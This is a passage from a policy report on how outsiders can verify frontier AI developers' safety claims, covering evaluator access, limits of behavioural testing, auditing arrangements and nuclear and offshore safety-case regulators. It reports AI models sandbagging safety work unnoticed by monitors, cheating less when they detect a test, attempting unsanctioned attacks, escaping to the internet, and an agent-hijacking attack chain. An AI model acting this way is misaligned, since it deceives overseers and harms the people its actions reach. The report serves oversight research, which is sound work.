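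With deeper access, a reviewer can tell whether a model is unable to do a task or refuses to do it. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of access. With black-box access, the reviewer sends requests and reads the answers, sometimes from a version of the model that the developer has not trained to refuse. Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as the probability the model assigns to each possible next word, and lets the reviewer retrain the model on chosen data, which can reveal abilities that ordinary questions miss. White-box access lets the reviewer examine all the model's internal workings.

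Deeper access could expose trade secrets or help attackers if a reviewer's notes leaked. Charnock and colleagues suggest ordinary precautions from other industries, such as temporary accounts, a log of what each reviewer opened, and work on the developer's premises.

Reviewers also need time. The EU's Code of Practice treats at least 20 working days as appropriate for most outside evaluations, but the outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less. That is long enough to run existing tests but seldom long enough to design new ones or repeat those that failed. If testing takes longer, however, the developer may keep changing the model in the meantime and release a different version from the one the reviewers examined.

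Some facts exist only in the company's records. METR, an independent testing organisation, wanted to know whether its findings agreed with OpenAI's internal results. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI attested that the two sets of results did not conflict. METR was then relying on management's word, as PwC had at Facebook. Full test reports and transcripts would have let METR check the claim.

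Transcripts help reviewers interpret even a simple score. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) accidentally set up one cyber test so that no model could solve it. The model it was testing tried so persistently to cheat that it set off a security alert. A reader who saw only a mark of "failed" would have learned nothing about the model's ability or its conduct.

After its models reached the open internet during security tests, Anthropic scanned its transcripts for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious. An outsider can't repeat the search without the transcripts, and would probably want to use a different company's model to review the flagged ones.

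Interviews can clarify what the documents leave vague. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case could have found out what "internal deployment" covered by asking the right person one question.

### The case against behavioural tests

Even full access may not settle the most important claims. In May 2026 two researchers at Lexsi Labs, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argued that regulators are asking tests to prove things they cannot prove. Their argument has four steps:

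1. New AI laws and codes expect evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, will not escape human control and has only a limited ability to cause a catastrophe.
2. Developers and outside testers mostly supply behavioural evidence, meaning records of what the model did in tests.
3. A model that hides an objective during a test leaves the same record as a model that has no such objective.
4. The record therefore can't verify that the objective is absent.

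Some researchers call a safety claim "fragile" if an independent party can't reproduce the check, or if the evidence doesn't support the step from the result to the claim. A fragile claim may still be true. They also compared 21 laws, codes and other frameworks with the access that independent testers usually get, and found that this access was not enough to check any framework's claims in full.

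The third step looks sound, but the first is overstated. The EU's Code and California's SB 53 require companies to assess their risks, not to prove that a model has no hidden objectives. Seth and Sankarapu infer a requirement for such proof from assumptions they think underlie the laws, and they checked only four of the 21 entries against the original legal text. They also wrongly say that SB 53 has no civil penalties. The practical danger is that a developer presents a good test result as proof and a regulator accepts it.

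Seth and Sankarapu still accept behavioural evidence for many claims, including claims about what a model can do, how biased it is, and how often a filter blocks a known type of attack. One success proves that a model can do something, and repeated tests can measure the other two.

Claims that a model lacks a dangerous skill are harder to classify as testable or untestable. The paper accepts behavioural tests for "narrow capability bounds" but rejects them for catastrophic capability. Whether such tests are reliable may depend on whether the model performs as well as it can. Kovacs (2026) reports in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* that an OpenAI model underperformed on some safety research tasks without disclosing it, and that the company's monitors mostly missed this. A low score therefore doesn't always mean low ability, which weakens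 safety cases that rely on poor test results, as DeepMind's did. Reviewers who can retrain the model have a better chance of finding out what it can do.

The argument does show that passing tests is not enough to establish that a model has no hidden objective or would never deceive its users.

### Replies to the argument

A test result can support an estimate of risk only if the model would behave much the same in real use. Some people argue that regulators rarely need proof, and that good tests can at least show a risk is small. Aircraft and medical devices are approved on that basis. Seth and Sankarapu answer that engineers know much more about how those products fail, and that physics and chemistry limit the conditions they face.

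A more promising reply is for the developer to change its claim, assuming that its model has bad aims and arguing that its restrictions and monitoring would prevent serious harm anyway. Reviewers could then try to defeat those safeguards, and behavioural tests are well suited to that. Seth and Sankarapu accept this approach but say it answers a different question, about the safeguards rather than the model. That may be the better question for a regulator deciding whether people are safe, provided the monitoring keeps working.

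Seth and Sankarapu want reviewers to look inside the model. One tool for this is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to recognise patterns in a model's internal activity. In one experiment they cite, probes caught 95–99% of deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. In another, teams tried to uncover a hidden objective that researchers had planted in a model. The teams with tools for examining the model's internals did much better than a team without access to its data.

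These results are encouraging, but a 1% false positive rate produces many false alarms when deception is rare. If one answer in 1,000 is deceptive, 100,000 answers would include 100 deceptive ones. The probe would catch at least 95 of them but also flag 999 honest answers, so fewer than one in ten flagged answers would be deceptive. That might be good enough for choosing which transcripts a person should read, but it would not verify that a model is honest.

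A probe may also respond to something that merely accompanies deception, and a developer could train a model to satisfy the probe. Seth and Sankarapu therefore propose a voluntary trial with three checks. The reviewer would test a probe, switch off parts of the model to see whether its refusals depend on them, and compare the model before and after safety training. The checks would run in a sealed computing environment that keeps the model secret. Someone independent of the developer would set the pass marks, and the reviewer would publish the result even if the checks failed.

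Independent pass marks would stop a developer from rewriting the standard as Facebook did. The main obstacle is model size. Seth and Sankarapu think the simpler checks are feasible now for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), but that the full set is not feasible for the largest models, which worry regulators most.

They also say what would change their minds. One such result would be testers routinely catching hidden objectives before release by watching behaviour alone.

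### Models that suspect a test

The argument would matter less if models behaved the same way in tests and in real use. In May 2026, AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which drew on 25 expert interviews, described how oversight might get worse. AISI then tracked the question in its tests of new models. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that let people catch a misbehaving AI agent were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. This also weakens safety cases that rely on monitoring rather than on the model having good aims.

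Models also often consider the possibility that they are being tested. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports Anthropic's finding that Mythos Preview privately did so in about 29% of transcripts. Constantin's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (2026) reports that Chinese models such as Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can also detect evaluations.

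A model can suspect that it is being tested without changing its behaviour. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compares how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar real tasks. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was under evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it the test's true purpose moved the results substantially in one direction, and telling it a false purpose moved them substantially in the other. The gap between tests and real tasks was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly.

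A small outside experiment, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), found a change in the more worrying direction. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs on a task that tempted it to, but in only 7% when the instructions began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. The result is still consistent with Hsu and Arnesen's, because the added sentence told the model what the test measured.

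Fable 5.2 also cheated very little across most of peralice's set of trap tasks, but it cheated on a programming task that nobody had designed as a trap. A developer who reported only the results from the trap tasks would have made the model look more honest than it was.

To see how this affects the value of a passed test, suppose that reviewers think a model has a 10% chance of behaving badly in real use, and that a well-behaved model always passes their test.

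| Chance that a badly behaved model passes | Chance that a model which passed is badly behaved |
|---|---|
| 20% | 2% |
| 90% | 9% |
| 100% | 10% |

The pass is valuable in the first row, but reviewers learn nothing from it in the last. Repeating the test would not help much, because a model that recognises it once will probably recognise it again. In the simple inspection model, d stays low however many reviewers the regulator employs.

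A failed test is still useful because it shows that the model can behave badly. But the test may overstate how often the model does so, if other models resemble the six that Hsu and Arnesen studied.

Testers can respond by making tests more realistic. AISI built a simulation of a coding agent working inside an AI company, which substantially reduced how often models considered that they might be under test. Souly, Kirk and colleagues' *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* reports no confirmed case of a model sabotaging safety research among the four tested. But two of the models often refused to take part, and a refusal doesn't show what a model would have done if it had agreed.

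Records of real use avoid part of the problem because the model is not being tested. But they only become available once the model is in use, and most belong to the developer or its customers.

### Testing a copy

AI regulators have one large advantage over privacy regulators. A developer can give an exact copy of a model to another party, who can run it repeatedly under controlled conditions, changing one thing at a time. Nobody can rerun what a company did with personal data last year, and the researchers who tracked data leaving phones could not follow it past the company's server.

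A reviewer of an AI system can hold test conditions steadier than a regulator comparing two companies' past privacy practices ever could. In September 2026, AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. AISI reports in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) that the model attempted attacks outside its instructions more often than two earlier OpenAI models did. AISI had switched off the filters that would normally block such attempts, and every action was simulated, so nobody was harmed.

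OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives the clearest example of outsiders finding what a developer had missed. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that can use websites on a person's behalf. CAISI used early access to learn how the system worked, then attacked the released version.

It found two previously unknown security flaws. At first its experts thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. But they then combined the flaws with a way of hijacking the AI agent itself, and the combined attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have taken over the agent's session and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

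During the same summer, AISI tested the safeguards meant to stop OpenAI's models from helping with biological weapons. OpenAI gave AISI unreleased versions of the safeguards, models without some of their usual restrictions, and the reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse. It also turned off some protections so that AISI could test the others separately. AISI sent more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. OpenAI made changes and AISI tested again, and the two met roughly every week. By the end, AISI considered the safeguards much stronger.

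Most of the detail comes from OpenAI, which benefits from looking cooperative, and NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) confirms the joint work only in outline. But a company has little reason to invent flaws in its own product. The case is also within what behavioural testing can show, because both institutes were looking for weaknesses that someone could demonstrate. A demonstrated attack is convincing whether or not the model can detect that it is being tested.

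Tests of copies also allow comparisons across the industry and over time. NIST describes a public competition in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 frontier models, and at least one attempt succeeded against every model. The UK government reported in December 2025 that the time AISI needed to find a general way round a model's safety rules had risen from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, though every system AISI tested was still vulnerable.

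The model is only part of what the public uses. The developer adds filters, software tools and monitoring, and can change any of them without changing the model. To test a claim about the product, a reviewer needs the whole system, not just a copy of the model.

### Access by invitation

The UK government's AISI has a large technical staff, but it depends on developers' consent to test their models. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. Later that month the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American officials had tested them, according to press reports cited in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). The White House had dropped the request by 11 October, according to *US reverses course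 on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026).

Testing dangerous abilities can also be risky. During one of AISI's cyber tests, AI agents with internet access acted against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests and tightened its controls on internet access. It resumed most testing around the start of October.

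The EU's AI Office is in a stronger position because Article 92 lets it demand access to a model. But the Code, which governs most outside testing, asks companies to give evaluators "appropriate" access without defining the term. Charnock and colleagues suggest black-box access for a minor update, grey-box access for a large jump in ability, and white-box access when the decision to release a model depends on the result. If the AI Office adopted a scale like this, developers could prepare the right access before a launch, and reviewers would not have to negotiate for it while the public was already using the model.

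## Safety auditors hired by AI developers

A regulator that can't hire enough reviewers could have the developers hire them instead, as the FTC did with Facebook and Google. The US government is now trying this with frontier AI, but without a legal order. Six companies have promised the White House that each will have an outside safety auditor by 31 December 2026.

### The White House accord

The heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) made this promise on 29 September, when they signed a four-point accord with President Trump. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the accord covers internal controls on what models can do and how they behave, staff with enough authority to stop models from hacking other systems, outside assessment, and a board committee to review progress. The White House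 announced no means of enforcement. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg called it "a start".

The accord had no deadlines until the companies met Trump's AI task force on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates they agreed on.

| Each company will | By |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
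| Appoint an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Say when it will introduce technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to have independent board members review its compliance | 31 January 2027 |

Each company will hire its auditor a month before it needs to have any standards to audit, which is an odd order. The standards are also internal, so if the auditors use them as their criteria, a company could respond to criticism by rewriting its standard, as Facebook did over the device makers. The board review is an even softer commitment, since the companies only "will aim to" hold it, in the White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

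The published terms leave most of the audit undecided:

- Scope: the auditor will "monitor model safety", which may or may not include computer security, use of models inside the company and decisions by managers.
- Standard: the six companies have no common criteria.
- Access: no rule guarantees the auditor any particular records, models or interviews.
- Publication: nobody has to publish the findings or send them to the government.
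- Completion: the auditor has no date by which to finish.
- Penalty: a company that hires nobody, or ignores what its auditor finds, breaks no law by doing so.

A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract for a narrow review of one model. The government might still fill in the details. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the director of national intelligence and the national cyber director run a working group on the accord. The task force gave itself 120 days from 15 October to settle how the government should handle AI. That period ends in mid-February, after both deadlines, and the task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first official meeting.

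### A plan for stricter audits

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described what a serious audit would involve. The auditor would check whether a company's safety claims are true and judge the company's practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The audits would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI.

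The auditor examines the whole company as well as its models, because a model can do harm before release and good test results don't show whether managers act on warnings. Duball writes that, on the day the companies signed the accord, The New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before its models broke into Hugging Face. The newspaper had seen company emails, which an auditor who only tested the model would not have read.

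Because audits vary in how much the auditor takes on trust, the plan grades them in four "AI Assurance Levels":

- Level 1 is the best of current practice. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mainly vouch for one system.
- At level 2, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the company.
- At level 3, the auditor takes still less for granted and checks more claims directly.
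- At level 4, the auditor can rule out any significant deception by the company.

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 soon for the leading developers. They think levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible and call for research and pilot audits to make them so. Even the best audit available today therefore could not rule out that the company had deceived the auditor. Publishing the level with the result would at least let readers know about this limit, which they could not learn from the word "audit" alone.

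Depending on the level, the auditor could see models' inner workings, training methods, records of how the company divides its computing power, and minutes of its safety decisions. A few members of the team could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that an AI system could summarise documents too secret for any outsider to read. That would be safer for the company, but the auditor would need a way to check the summaries, particularly if the company's own model wrote them.

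Each finding would come with a list of the assumptions behind it, and would lapse when one of them no longer held. A new release or a serious incident would trigger another review. The outside reviewers of DeepMind's safety case, which was valid for four months, wanted something similar.

To keep auditors independent, the plan would make them disclose their financial ties to developers. Standard contract terms would stop developers from shopping around for a lenient auditor, and anyone moving between an auditor and a developer would have to wait before starting the new job. Auditors could set their own criteria instead of confirming the developer's. The developer could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions.

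### Why not leave it to government?

Brundage and colleagues favour a market of private auditors, some commercial and some non-profit, because they don't want audits to depend on governments alone for expertise, staff and speed. The EU AI Office's slow hiring supports this concern. They add that an auditor who works with several developers can compare them and pass on good methods, although a government inspector could do the same.

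Auditors would not replace regulators under this plan. Audits need standards worth checking and strong incentives for developers to meet them, and auditors can't create those by themselves. The plan includes a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US body that oversees accounting firms. The non-profit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. Governments could also require audits of the AI systems they buy, and insurers could use the results when they set terms.

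Wide participation matters too. If only careful developers pay for audits, their rivals gain a cost advantage and the riskiest companies go unexamined. A voluntary accord is weak on this point because any company can stay out.

The argument about skill and speed supports using private auditors, but not letting developers choose them. A regulator could select private auditors, direct their work and charge the developer, as Gray proposed for the FTC. The EU's AI Office can already appoint outside experts to evaluate a model. Several of the plan's authors work for organisations that assess AI companies, including three at METR, so they may overrate what such organisations can do.

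### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, the testing organisation that once had to rely on OpenAI's own account of internal results, has come closest to doing such an audit. Since 2025 it has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. These reports, much like safety cases, set out the company's argument that its models pose little danger.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covered the risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might, of their own accord, do something that contributed to a later catastrophe. METR had about two months, during which it read the unredacted report, a separate review by an internal Anthropic team and sample data from the company's tests.

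METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions about how it had trained the model. The answers were management assertions, like those PwC relied on at Facebook, but METR tried to check them by asking to interview employees who had not seen them. Anthropic invited volunteers, but METR had interviewed only one employee by the time it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

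Follow-up questions were more productive. Anthropic first answered that its training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because it can teach a model to leave bad intentions out of the text that monitors read. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked into it again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. The first answer looks like an honest mistake.

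In March 2026 came METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), about a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions. METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but had two major disagreements with the evidence:

- Anthropic's case that the model had no dangerous goals relied on artificial test scenarios, and Anthropic had not studied in depth whether the model recognised them as tests. METR also knew of real misbehaviour, such as cheating on tasks, and suspected that there was more.
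- Anthropic had little evidence of what the model could not do. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

METR looked at the survey more closely in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May 2026. In that section, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not yet take over research and development. The survey's main question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The most reassuring answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who thought the chance was 40% would have counted as reassured.

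Even so, five of the 16 answered differently. Three thought the model could probably do the job, and two thought it already could. Anthropic went back to those five and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR, which had seen only summaries of these conversations, saw no sign of strong pressure on the five but warned that people may give safer answers when talking to their employer than in a survey.

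One of the five had never directly answered the question. In its original review, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for counting the missing answer as a "no". METR dropped the criticism from an updated version of the review because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but thought Anthropic's evidence was not enough to establish it. METR relied on its own tests and on the months people had used the model without any credible report of it automating a field of research. An auditor working before a release would not have that record of use. METR's review is more informative than an overall opinion like PwC's because it separates the conclusion from the quality of the argument for it.

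### What the public could not see

Anthropic's redactions were minor at first. It removed five passages from the public version of the report on Opus 4.6, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR read all five and agreed that publishing them would not have helped the public much, although one of the four was commercially sensitive but not intellectual property. METR also reworded one minor point in its own review to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model.

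Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the March and May reviews. It did not, and METR said it wanted future agreements to allow only redactions.

Redaction became a much bigger issue in November. METR had spent eleven weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the study involved the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, about 15 interviews, and internal data on matters such as computing power and headcount, and METR was not paid. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times.

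According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. This reason is plausible, since rivals would want a method for speeding up AI research. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions, and it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. But much of the redacted evidence was open to interpretation, and other experts can't check whether they would have read it differently.

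A second document published that day shows what a private version can add. Anthropic's public risk report for August described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two but considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. A regulator with only the public report would have seen a firmer answer than the private version gave.

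Companies have also limited what METR examines. After the Hugging Face breach, three researchers worked at OpenAI for six days, again without payment. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that they covered events between 26 June and 13 July. The scope excluded OpenAI's own investigation and repairs. It also excluded the earlier episodes during training, which would have shown whether OpenAI had missed a warning.

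### The questions that Facebook's assessors left

The FTC's experience with Facebook and Google suggests what to ask about any auditor that a company hires.

| | White House accord | Brundage and colleagues | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor? | The company | The company, on standard terms | Anthropic and METR, by agreement |
| Who pays? | Presumably the company | Undecided, but they want alternatives to company fees | METR's donors; Anthropic supplies free use of its models |
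| Who writes the criteria? | Undecided; each company writes its own internal standards | The auditor, using outside standards where they exist | METR, but it judges the argument Anthropic chose to make |
| Can the auditor rely on management's word? | Undecided | Less at each higher level | Often, though it questions some answers |
| Who gets the full report? | Undecided | The board, executives and sometimes regulators | Anthropic; the public sees what remains after redactions |
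| What follows a bad finding? | Nothing specified | Possible loss of customers, contracts or insurance | Anthropic may revise its report |

Of these auditors, METR has the most independent funding. It is funded by donations, has taken no money from AI companies and refuses gifts from employees of frontier developers. But it does accept a significant amount of free model use from the companies, which it needs for its research.

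Even a reviewer who takes no fee can depend on the developer for access, and a developer that dislikes one review can refuse the next. In a pilot exercise early in 2026, METR let participating companies withdraw silently at any point before they approved the use of their non-public information, so readers can't know whether any company left because of what METR was finding. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

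Someone inside the company could also commission the review. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's board, can request an outside review of the risk report. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the trust had not requested one for the August report. An auditor who answered to the trust would still work for Anthropic, but not for the managers who wrote the report.

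All three arrangements are weakest on what happens after a bad finding. In the simple inspection model, if the penalty F is zero, a dishonest company has no reason to change, even when a perfect auditor checks every claim. Damage to the company's reputation could raise F, but only if the finding becomes public, which the accord does not require.

Audits without penalties can still correct honest mistakes, as METR's question about training did. They may also reach a regulator indirectly, because the EU's Code of Practice makes developers include outside evaluators' reports in their model reports. An audit that a company commissions for the White House might therefore end up at the AI Office, which can impose fines.

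### Licences and the supply of auditors

Whether auditors should need a licence is in dispute in Washington. On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress. The draft would not require evaluators to have a licence, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main AI bill before Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, so the evaluators' findings would matter even more.

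An auditor that approves everything may win more business from developers. If auditors needed licences, a regulator could put such an auditor out of business by withdrawing its licence. Licensing matters most when developers choose their own auditors, because a regulator that appoints auditors can stop using the bad ones.

However, a strict licence introduced now would shrink a very small profession, and nobody yet knows which qualifications make someone good at this work. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation scheme with several tiers and specialist endorsements, which could let newcomers start with simpler audits. A licence would also not fix the standard that auditors check against. PwC, a major accounting firm approved by the FTC, still passed a control that Facebook had weakened.

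The shortage of people may be harder to fix than the rules. METR's November assessment covered one question at one company and took nearly seven person-months, counted the same way as the four for the DeepMind review. If each of the six companies in the accord had one such assessment a year for each of the four main risks in the EU's list, the 24 assessments would take about 165 person-months. That is the work of about 16 people, assuming each works 10.5 months a year after holidays, as in the estimate for the AI Office.

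METR lists 27 technical staff, who also do its research. It says it lacks the expertise to judge biological and chemical weapons or cybersecurity, so it could not cover all four risks alone. Several specialist groups would have to work together on each audit, as Brundage and colleagues expect. Large accounting and consulting firms could supply more people quickly, but few of them would know how to test a frontier model.

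Some of the same specialists already work for governments. METR has a contract to advise the AI Office on assessing loss of control and receives funding from the UK's AI Security Institute. If the six companies take up more of METR's time, it may have less for regulators.

Better pay would attract more people. Barnes, METR's founder, wrote that fundraising limits how many people it can hire, especially given the salaries at AI companies. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should be paid fairly. Fees from developers would let auditors grow faster than donations do, but would bring back the financial dependence that METR avoids. A regulator could instead pay auditors from a levy on all frontier developers, so that no auditor's income depended on pleasing the company it was checking.

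## Safety-case regulators in nuclear power, offshore oil and aviation

Self-assessment does not always lead to weak checking. Nuclear operators, oil companies and aircraft makers also write the first assessment of their own safety, and some of their regulators have had the same trouble as the privacy authorities. But Britain's nuclear and offshore regulators check much more closely, partly because an operator needs their agreement before it can go ahead.

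### Permission to run a reactor

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) oversees about 35 licensed sites in Britain, including power stations, a submarine dockyard and the Sellafield waste complex. The company that runs a site writes its safety case. An important change usually goes through these steps:

1. The company updates its safety case, and colleagues who did not work on it criticise it.
2. ONR's specialists examine parts of it against their own published principles. They choose the parts by risk and do not check every page.
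3. They ask questions, inspect the plant if necessary and may demand more analysis.
4. The company waits at a "hold point" until ONR agrees that it can continue.

The Hartlepool power station went through this process in the year to March 2026. Its reactor cores contain graphite bricks, which lose weight as they age. EDF, the operator, updated its safety case to show that the cores would still be safe with lighter bricks. According to ONR's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025/26* (2026), the regulator made a targeted assessment of the new safety case and lifted the hold point, so the station can use its cores for longer.

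In the same year, ONR raised Hartlepool to its highest level of regulatory attention because reportable events and other warning signs had increased during a long shutdown of both reactors. ONR could accept the graphite argument and still think the station needed to improve.

ONR had an average of 658 full-time staff that year, or about 19 per site, while Ireland's data protection authority has at most one staff member for every 14 organisations. Some ONR staff don't work on particular sites, and the sites need different amounts of attention. At 12 former power stations, industrial hazards now outweigh nuclear ones, so ONR is shifting its work there towards ordinary construction and workplace safety.

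The companies pay for nearly all of this work, which cost ONR £99.6 million and brought in £99.5 million in fees and charges. Because ONR charges for the work it does, it collects more when a safety case is difficult to check. The Irish privacy authority's budget has no such link to its workload.

ONR also examines reactor designs before anyone builds them in Britain. It spent £18.1 million on this in 2025/26, when it was assessing three small reactor designs. ONR's fee-funded work costs about £151,000 per employee, so that sum would pay for roughly 120 people for a year, or 480 person-months per design. At the pace of the DeepMind review, checking one model's safety cases for all four of the EU's main AI risks would take 16 person-months. ONR's figure is about 30 times larger, though the comparison is crude because overheads inflate ONR's costs and a reactor has many more parts to check.

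ONR also keeps its specialists. Only 6.1% of staff left during the year, and pay averaged about £82,000.

The results look good, although most of the evidence comes from the regulator. In ONR's *Satisfactory performance in UK nuclear industry, reports regulator* (2025), the chief inspector said that most inspections in 2024/25 found good compliance. Reported incidents rose by 16%, while significant events fell slightly. As with data breaches, a rise in reports can mean more faults or more honest reporting.

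The power to withhold permission can delay safe projects as well as dangerous ones. After a government review in 2025, ONR promised to remove unnecessary burdens. It has already shortened its technical guides by an average of 36%.

### Offshore oil after Piper Alpha

On 6 July 1988, explosions and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. Workers had started a pump without knowing that colleagues had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, reported in 1990 that government inspections of the platform had been superficial and had missed obvious faults.

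Cullen accepted that the inspectorate had long been short of staff, but he doubted whether inspections of that kind could ever show how well a company managed safety. In the terms used for privacy regulators, he found both a capacity gap and an information gap, and thought more visits would close only the capacity gap.

Lord Cullen recommended that each operator write a safety case and submit it to the regulator for acceptance. The government moved responsibility for offshore safety to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) from the Department of Energy, which was also responsible for oil production. The new rules took effect in 1993, and existing installations could not operate after November 1995 without an accepted safety case. HSE charges operators for its work.

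When HSE accepts a safety case, it considers the operator's arrangements sound enough to go ahead, but the operator remains legally responsible for safety.

Evaluations of the system have been mixed. The US presidential commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster found that from 2004 to 2009, deaths per hour worked were more than four times as high in American waters as in European waters, although many of the same companies worked in both. The commission recommended that the United States add something like a safety case to its detailed rules.

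That comparison supports the European approach but does not isolate the effect of safety cases. European countries had different rules, and the work and weather also differed. Many offshore deaths come from falls, lifting accidents and transport, so a low death rate is not good evidence that a country has prevented another disaster like Piper Alpha.

A regulator that accepts a safety case still has to inspect the plant afterwards, because equipment can deteriorate. For example, a safety case may rely on a water-spray system that worked when HSE accepted the document but has rusted since. Between 2004 and 2007, HSE inspected nearly 100 offshore installations, about 40% of the total, and reported widespread maintenance problems. These problems had developed even though operators already had to appoint independent experts to verify their safety-critical equipment.

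### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The judge Charles Haddon-Cave explained in a speech to nuclear engineers that fuel had leaked and ignited on an exposed hot pipe (*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, 2017).

BAE Systems, which made RAF Nimrod XV230, and a Ministry of Defence project team wrote the aircraft's safety case, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The government asked Haddon-Cave, then a barrister, to find out why the safety case had failed. His report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. He called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" (quoted in Aerossurance, *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave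 Review*).

The people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so the safety case became paperwork to support what they already believed. Lack of time does not explain the result. According to Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’*, the work took four years, and earlier incidents should have alerted them to the danger.

The Nimrod Review described how each participant relied on another. BAE left many hazards open or unclassified and did not tell the ministry how many. The project team then rated the fire risk as tolerable, and QinetiQ supported the work without reading BAE's reports. Despite the manufacturer's analysis, the customer's review and the independent adviser, nobody had properly checked whether fuel could reach the hot pipe.

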